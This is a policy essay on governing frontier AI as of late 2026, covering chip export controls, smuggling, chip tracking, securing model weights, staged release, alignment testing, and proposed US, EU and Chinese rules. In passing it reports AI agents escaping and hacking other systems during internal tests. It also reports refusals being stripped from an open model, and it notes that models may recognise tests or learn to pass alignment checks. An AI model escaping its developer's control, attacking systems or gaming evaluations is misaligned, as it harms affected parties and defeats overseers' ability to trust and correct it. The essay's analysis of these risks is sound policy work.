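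Small losses matter less with chips than with nuclear material. A few kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb, but a few hundred missing chips make little difference to a project that needs 100,000.

Proposals for controlling chips usually combine five measures.

| Control | How it works | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Sellers need permission to ship chips to certain countries | In force |
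| Chip register | Sellers record who holds each chip | Proposed |
| Location checks | Chips answer signals that show roughly where they are | Voluntary; Congress is considering a requirement |
| Reporting by cloud providers | Providers tell the government about large customers | US requirement revoked in 2025; limits on renting to Chinese companies in force |
| Functions built into hardware | Chips stop working, or work less well, outside set limits | Proposed |

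### Export licences

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. By February 2026 the government had decided to let China buy the H200, one generation behind Nvidia's best chip, so that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that the sales would help those companies train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's efforts to replace American chips.

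A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. The rule also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule's export control on certain model weights.

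The new rule also covers rented chips. Before it, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

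### How many chips get through

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes (Caro, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR, he had never before acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China (*What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). In his written testimony, he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them to China (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

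Senators mostly wanted to know how many chips had gone missing, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia didn't tell them. They repeatedly asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Chris McGuire describes its rise in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In October 2023 the United States barred sales of AI chips to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere in the world. Three weeks later a new Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, and within four days Megaspeed was a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

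Alibaba then promised to become a major customer, and Megaspeed received billions of dollars in financing to buy chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was officially Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang says he did not believe the company was diverting chips, and investigators have not yet established how many reached China. Regardless of what they find, a company with almost no money or experience easily qualified as a buyer.

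Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled are rough, because prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes and researchers have to guess how many others went undetected. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The records that outsiders can check cover far fewer. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months, and traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the price those buyers paid, about $30,000 a chip, 450,000 chips would cost over $13 billion, about 900 times Kondi's two totals combined.

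Journalists have found larger cases. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The estimate of 450,000 could still be far off, but smuggling is clearly substantial.

### Registers and location checks

A record of sales isn't enough to track chips, as Nvidia's accounts show. In its 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore provided 18% of its revenue, but chips shipped there provided less than 2%, Caro reports. Many customers used Singapore only to handle their invoices. A register would track each chip by a unique number from the factory until its owner destroyed it, and everyone who sold it would have to report the transfer. Belfield thinks the register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet,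 Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give every seller a reason to check its customers.

Auditors would only have to examine a random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre has sold 1% of its chips to smugglers. If auditors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

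Between audits, a regulator could check locations remotely. A server in a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

*greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2*

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Hong Kong is about 2,500 km away, so the chip can't be there. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. To fake a location in Malaysia, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a machine there.

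Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would cost about $25,000 each, or at most $12.5 million in total, per year. These costs are very small compared with the value of the chips. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared these timed signals with GPS, video inspections and other methods, and judged that only the signals and physical inspections were accurate and secure enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signals did, Tavenner reports.

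A chip that its owner keeps off the internet won't reply, so the regulator learns only that it is missing and has to send someone to look. Even when a chip's location is known, it may not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article also says real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, but Nvidia's engineers apparently disagree. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could meet the tracking requirements in his bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia's trade association had publicly called those requirements "potentially infeasible".

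Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, was part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill in November. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose location checks, periodic audits or another method, and could keep a register of exported chips but wouldn't have to. Rehman argues that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. This is a good objection, and IAEA inspectors already make some visits at short notice for the same reason.

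Some chips are already tracked. Nvidia has deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence that customers can use to monitor their chips, and it could show what country the chips are in. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Smugglers can evade both methods, since Nvidia's tool is optional and they can throw away the trackers.

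### Cloud reporting and built-in limits

Even a perfect register wouldn't show who was renting the chips. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, described the November rule as a response to this kind of access. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers, and a developer can rent through a shell company, just as Megaspeed's backers could have bought chips through one.

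President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told American companies to report large training runs and large cloud jobs for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield would go further and give auditors regular, anonymous reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. One technique is to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, so companies wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets.

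Other proposals would build the limits into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) collects several. With offline licensing, a chip would do a set amount of work and then stop until its owner entered a new code from the regulator. With a fixed set, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others, so nobody could join thousands into a training cluster. Uranium has no equivalent of either method. If these methods worked, they would restrain an owner even where inspectors couldn't go.

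These built-in controls aren't ready, as Al Ramiah and colleagues accept. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years, and they wouldn't affect the millions of chips already sold. Many buyers would also refuse a chip that a foreign government could stop. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia responded that they contain no "kill switches". An American requirement to add something similar would help Huawei sell its own chips.

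### The Secure Chips Agreement

All these controls deny chips to certain countries without offering them much in return. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a bargain modelled on the NPT. Members would sell large numbers of the best chips only to countries that regulate frontier training and pass checks by a new International AI Agency. A country that failed could qualify later. Members would begin with a register, then add random audits and assign responsibility for lost chips. After that they would require security features in the hardware, and finally withhold chips from countries outside the system.

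The countries that make the chips might join because they don't want developers moving to "compute havens" with weaker rules, as companies move to tax havens. Other countries would join so they could keep buying chips. Only a handful of supplier countries would need to agree at first, so the proposal would be much easier to start than a treaty with nearly 200 members. The proposal would also offer China a way to qualify, though Belfield expects the agency would probably start without China.

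Belfield expects some importers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent the agreement. A bigger problem is that the suppliers would have to keep their own promises. American policy on selling chips to China has gone from strict to looser and partly back in two years, so a country might reasonably doubt that the reward or the penalty would last. Belfield also wrote in September 2024 that smuggling seemed fairly small, but that no longer looks right.

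The agreement would also need rules on releasing models. Otherwise, a company in an approved country could publish a model's weights, making them available even to those who had been refused the chips.

### What 16 chips can do

How much smuggling matters depends on how many chips a developer needs. The time a training run takes is

*time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)*

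One draft treaty would not monitor clusters of up to sixteen H100s, which fill two ordinary servers. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but training uses only part of that speed. At 40%, a reasonable figure, sixteen H100s do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Belfield says GPT-4 took, would last about five years on such a cluster. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold, it would last six months.

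| H100 chips at 40% utilisation | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 40 minutes | 7 hours | 1 month |

The last column is the best argument for chip control. A cluster that fits in a basement could not feasibly complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, and even 1,000 chips would take so long that the result would be obsolete. The limit on renting to Chinese companies has a similar effect. With 760 H100s, a developer could finish 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks but would need more than ten years for 10²⁶.

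The middle columns are less reassuring. Epoch AI estimates that the required compute falls sixfold each year, so a tenfold fall takes about 15 months. Somebody with 16 chips would therefore finish sooner by waiting 15 months and then training for six months than by starting a five-year run today. After five years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ to cover the same ability, and a single H100 can perform that many operations in less than four days. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to lower the limit whenever a model matches an earlier one with less compute. That would keep the limit accurate for a while, but it would soon cover ordinary university computers.

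Another weakness is that a government could plausibly gather enough smuggled chips for a frontier training run, though the estimated 450,000 are probably scattered among many owners. If they were all in one place and each were as fast as an H100, they could do 10²⁶ operations in about a week.

### Many sites and Chinese chips

A developer can train a model on chips in more than one building. Chips usually exchange results after every training step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In their experiments, this cut communication about 500-fold. The following year the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The training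 took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶.

Spreading a training run across many sites makes it harder to spot from satellite pictures or electricity bills, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. A developer would need about 500 unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s to do 10²⁶ operations in a year, even if splitting the work didn't slow it down. A company would struggle to hide that many clusters, and although a government might manage it, a register would still show that somebody had bought 8,000 chips. The November rule also treats data centres that work together as a single data centre, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule's limit just by renting in several places.

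Chips made in China are a more serious gap in these controls, because no American register, licence or location check applies to them. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its production of AI chips in 2026, though Huawei's remained well behind in quality and quantity. DeepSeek tried and failed to train V4 on Huawei's chips, which suggests that this lag still mattered in 2026. The MATCH Act would put Chinese chipmakers further behind by banning exports to China of an older but still important type of ASML machine. McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations expects Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

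Export controls on chips can slow China down, perhaps for years, but they also give it a reason to build a supply chain that foreigners can't interrupt. If it succeeds, only an agreement that includes China could limit how many chips its developers have. Chips are most like uranium in that a smuggler or criminal gang can't build a supply chain of its own.

### Models that people already have

Chip controls are weakest once training has finished. Running a model takes only about a third as many operations per token as training it, and fine-tuning also takes little computing. Fine-tuning a model with 27 billion weights on 10 million tokens of text takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one H100 can do in just over an hour. That is about 1/600,000 of the 10²⁴ operations in the example above. Larger models cost more to alter, but Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals with only about $4,400 of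 rented computing.

Legal data centres also run these models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, notes that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips also gives Chinese models a way to spread. A cloud provider could refuse to host a particular model, but its chips can't easily distinguish an altered copy from an ordinary one. A gaming card in someone's home isn't in any register, and a location check would show only that the card was in that home.

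Compute limits how many copies of a model one person can run. A hobbyist with a gaming card couldn't launch tens of thousands of agents the way OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. Controls on large clusters could make it harder to run that many agents, even with a downloaded model, but they wouldn't stop one person from asking one copy for help with a pathogen or an attack on a hospital.

Chip controls can keep the number of developers training new frontier models small and make a secret project slow and risky, as long as smuggling stays well below the hundreds of thousands of chips in current estimates. But chip controls can't stop those few developers from publishing their models, so whether a model spreads that way depends on the rules for releasing it.

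## What rules would the models themselves need?

Rules on release have to take effect before a developer publishes a model's weights, but by the time of publication the developer has already trained the model, stored its weights and usually put it to work inside the company. Someone could steal the model before then, or it could do harm on its own, so the rules would have to start with training.

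### Guarding the weights

The usual guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, including software flaws, physical break-ins and bribery. They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

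| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

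A careful company can reach about the third level with known methods. It keeps few copies of the weights, lets few employees work with them, and requires two people to approve any access. It can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that store them. Copying a 3.6-terabyte model takes an hour at a gigabyte a second but about six weeks at a megabyte a second, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic described measures of this kind in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), but it designed them mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level would take years of work and help from governments' own security agencies.

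Anthropic has since gone further. It delayed the main training of its next model from November 2026 until at least January, partly to better secure its weights, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). It now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted clusters, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Many were probably minor, but a company with that many problems probably could not have kept out a determined state.

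A leak by an employee may do more to spread personal models than theft by a state. A government that steals a frontier model has good reason to keep it secret, so the theft adds one dangerous holder, while an employee who posts the weights online on principle gives them to everyone. Protecting against insiders also costs less than protecting against states, so a regulator could reasonably require the third level at once and give developers a deadline for the fourth.

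### Checks during training and before release

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that some of the most serious risks might come from models that companies use internally. Developers would therefore need to assess a frontier model when they start training it and again before they use it.

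Somebody also has to check that the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic has filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August it disclosed that these filters had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Few contractors are likely to be bioterrorists, but the lapse happened at a company that worries about biological weapons more than most.

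Open and closed models need different tests before release. Because people can remove an open model's safeguards, Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the standard for approving one "may be prohibitively high". They want CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to develop tests for open models now. If officials have no such tests when a frightening model appears, they will probably just ban it.

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before publishing it is the best precedent for such a test. Few small developers could afford to do the same, but a rule could exempt models that are much less capable than those already public. The rule would still have to count improvements cumulatively, to prevent the creep that OpenAI's researchers warned about.

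After testing, a developer can release a model in stages. The developer might start with government testers, then add the companies that maintain important software, then customers who have proved their identity, and finally the public. Each stage gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before more people have access. The developer can reverse any stage as long as it keeps the weights to itself.

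The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly officials can act on a hosted model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that officials also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of the month. They call the process arbitrary and its legal authority unclear. Still, officials could reverse these decisions, which they couldn't have done if the models' weights had been published.

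Publishing the weights should therefore be a separate, final stage that requires more than waiting a set time. For hacking, the further condition might be that the makers of major browsers and operating systems have fixed the flaws the model found. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead might have been enough for software companies to deal with Mythos. Vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take far longer to put in place, so a model that could really help a novice make a pathogen might have to stay closed for years.

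### Publishers, hosts and the impossibility of recall

An open-weight model is much harder to recall than a car, because there is no list of its owners and each of them can make more copies. If each of gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads were a separate copy and 99.9% of the holders obeyed an order to delete them, 3,000 copies from a single month would remain, and any remaining holder could undo the recall by sharing a copy anonymously.

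Removing a model from popular websites can still reduce its use. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models made to imitate real people. Users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face within about two months, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025). But the Oxford study of deepfakes had counted almost 35,000 such models, so most may have become harder to find. That might stop a teenager acting on impulse, though a determined person could still get one.

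Removal should work better against the largest models, because most people can't run them at home and rent access from a hosting company instead. None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI's researchers refused to help attack Firefox. A law could require such companies to filter requests, keep records and stop serving a listed model within hours. This would restore some safeguards for everyone who rents access, although gangs could still run the model on their own servers.

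Sites that store models would also need to recognise altered copies. They could do this by comparing a copy's weights with the original's, since a lightly fine-tuned copy stays close to the original. A digital fingerprint of the file isn't enough, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Before release, the publisher would have to tell the regulator, test an altered version, and share the results with people who might have to defend against it.

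Officials need to agree on a plan for this in advance. Somebody has to confirm that the model is dangerous, order hosts to remove it, and warn software makers or laboratories about what it can do. The warning may help more than the removal, and it shouldn't wait for a public argument about whether to ban the model, because attackers can use that time too.

### Can anyone test a model for alignment?

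A government that wanted to ban unaligned AI would need to know which systems were unaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed attempts to show that a company's models are safe in this sense. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone noticing. If these judgements were wrong, it says, the company's monitoring and other defences would probably stop most of the harm. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

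The company also listed ways it could be mistaken. The models might recognise tests more often than it believes, misbehave only in circumstances its testers hadn't tried, or suddenly gain new abilities as they grow.

On 20 October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident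 that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review let METR check whether the argument was coherent and see examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. But it could not establish that the models were aligned. A judgement based on the models' limited ability also goes out of date quickly. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

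METR had much better access for that assessment. From 15 October, six of its staff could use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up its veto over their risk analysis, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers therefore know that evidence was withheld, but they have to trust METR on the most important points.

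Better access also led to a less reassuring view of how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Even with full access, evaluators would lack settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A model can score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks companies' claims are too vague to verify. Evaluators should therefore produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

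Some simple statistics show how much testing would be needed even if models never cheated. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of situations, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs about

*n ≈ 3 ÷ p*

tests without a single failure. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is 300,000 tests. A model that passed them all and then handled a million tasks a day could still misbehave up to ten times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't tell the difference. Most misbehaviour would be harmless, but a tester can't easily stage the rare situations in which it wouldn't be.

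The effect of a ban on unaligned systems would therefore depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If developers had to show that a model was aligned, METR's judgement suggests that Anthropic's models would have failed, and few other frontier models would be likely to pass. If the government had to prove that a model was misaligned, nearly all of them would pass. Legislators could avoid this problem by setting rules for things that are easier to measure, such as abilities, access and security. They could then require stronger evidence of alignment for more capable models. Even a perfect test of an open-weight model would cover only the version the developer submitted, not the versions other people made from it.

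### Would existing and proposed rules reach a model published abroad?

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

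So the Act can cover a Chinese open-weight model that Europeans can download. The Commission can order a company to recall a model, but that won't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A publisher with no European customers may also ignore a fine. The Act does little to deter people who alter models, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat them as the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took a tiny fraction of that.

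The Act may also have a gap before a model reaches the market, because it exempts research and testing at that stage. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped and hacked other systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

American law requires much less. The White House reviews models before release, but the reviews are voluntary and reportedly exclude open models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of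 Artificial Intelligence. A ban based on traits would not require testing alignment, but a broad list could also cover useful models already on sale. American courts could enforce such a law against hosts and users in the United States, but not against a publisher in Beijing.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, sets a very high bar for government action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What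 Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The companies they evaluated could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

The word "imminent" fits open-weight models badly. A model that thousands of gangs might use for years could do far more than $1 billion in damage even if no one could point to an attack about to happen. A judge could wait for clearer evidence before stopping a hosted model, but by the time that evidence appeared for an open one, it would be too late to stop it.

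Amodei's proposals are more ambitious. His September essay set out three steps: outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

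*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. According to Parekh, Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has started with 14. The wait would delay progress by less than its full length because researchers could keep using the older model.

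To pace AI development, Amodei had considered capping the computing power used for research. He now prefers blocking models that pass a threshold of ability without matching improvements in safety, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). That rewards a company for making its models safer, but it requires regulators to judge whether the safety improvements are sufficient, which METR found hard to do. OpenAI's leaders published a similar call for shared limits the same day, but it gave government no role. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would stop a foreign publisher only if its own government adopted them, and they might exempt a developer half a year behind.

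China is best placed to stop the release of the strongest open models, because its companies publish most of them. In July, Shen (2026) wrote in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that officials there face a choice, because open releases have helped Chinese companies compete with American ones but carry growing security risks. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, said China might conclude that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Z.ai published GLM-5.3 the following month, so any decision to stop such releases had not yet taken effect.

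China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public inside the country, so they do little about weights that foreigners download. In November 2026 the government's planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). A Chinese limit on publishing models would slow the spread of open models more than any of the American proposals, at least until developers elsewhere caught up.

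| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on an open-weight model published abroad |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Covers models offered in the EU, but can't retrieve copies |
| US review before release | Voluntary | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before Congress | Could stop American hosts, but not the publisher |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | Could block American use in an imminent emergency |
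| Amodei's principles | Partly in use at Anthropic | None unless the publisher's government adopts them |
| Chinese limits on release | Under discussion | Could stop Chinese publishers before release |

### Are developers writing the rules for themselves?

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei wants the government to require of everyone what Anthropic already does, and that the company can revise its promises when they become inconvenient. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Evaluators who earn far less than the employees they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and evaluators whom the company pays as much as its own staff will resemble Enron's auditors. Bank supervisors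 can resist this pressure because the law places them in the bank and can punish the bank.

The leaked bill made this criticism more convincing. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and wrote that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of it.

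Amodei replied to another critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing choices that he said had cost Anthropic money, including supporting California's AI safety law, applying strict filters on biology and delaying Mythos. He accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and agrees that the costs were real, but thinks circumstances forced some of the choices.

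Amodei's second essay answers some of the objections. He now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) notes this with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. But Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments, so the company could drop them. A better test of Anthropic's intentions will be whether it lobbies for a law that lets an agency stop the company's training runs.

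Self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would protect Anthropic from free competing models, but it would also slow the spread of those weights. Companies that publish models or sell the chips to run them have their own interest in opposing the ban. But self-interest is a good reason not to let developers choose or pay their own inspectors. A government could charge every frontier developer a fee, use it to pay evaluators properly, and assign them to companies.

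## How could an international agreement be verified and enforced?

A government can inspect its own AI companies, but a rival government has little reason to believe what its inspectors report. An international agreement would need verification methods that both sides trust and consequences that would deter cheating.

Panda and McKeon distinguish two traditions of verification, and an agreement to limit frontier training would need both. The IAEA checks that civilian work stays civilian, while arms control verification checks that rival governments are keeping agreed limits. Arms control methods range from on-site inspection to remote monitoring. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray trucks leaving former missile factories. For the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, a worldwide network of sensors monitors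 from a distance. With AI, the arms control checks would be harder than the civilian ones, because the United States and China would worry most about each other's secret government projects.

A promise to stop companies publishing dangerous weights would be much easier to check, because anyone can see when weights are published. If a Chinese company released a banned model, American officials could download it and test it the same day. The two governments might argue about whether the model was over the limit, or whether an anonymous leak was deliberate, but they wouldn't have to inspect military bases. For personal models, getting governments to make the promise and punish a breach is harder than checking compliance.

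### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The researchers want to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last decades, because they think nobody knows how to align such AI.

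The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would enforce limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Training | Operations | Rule |
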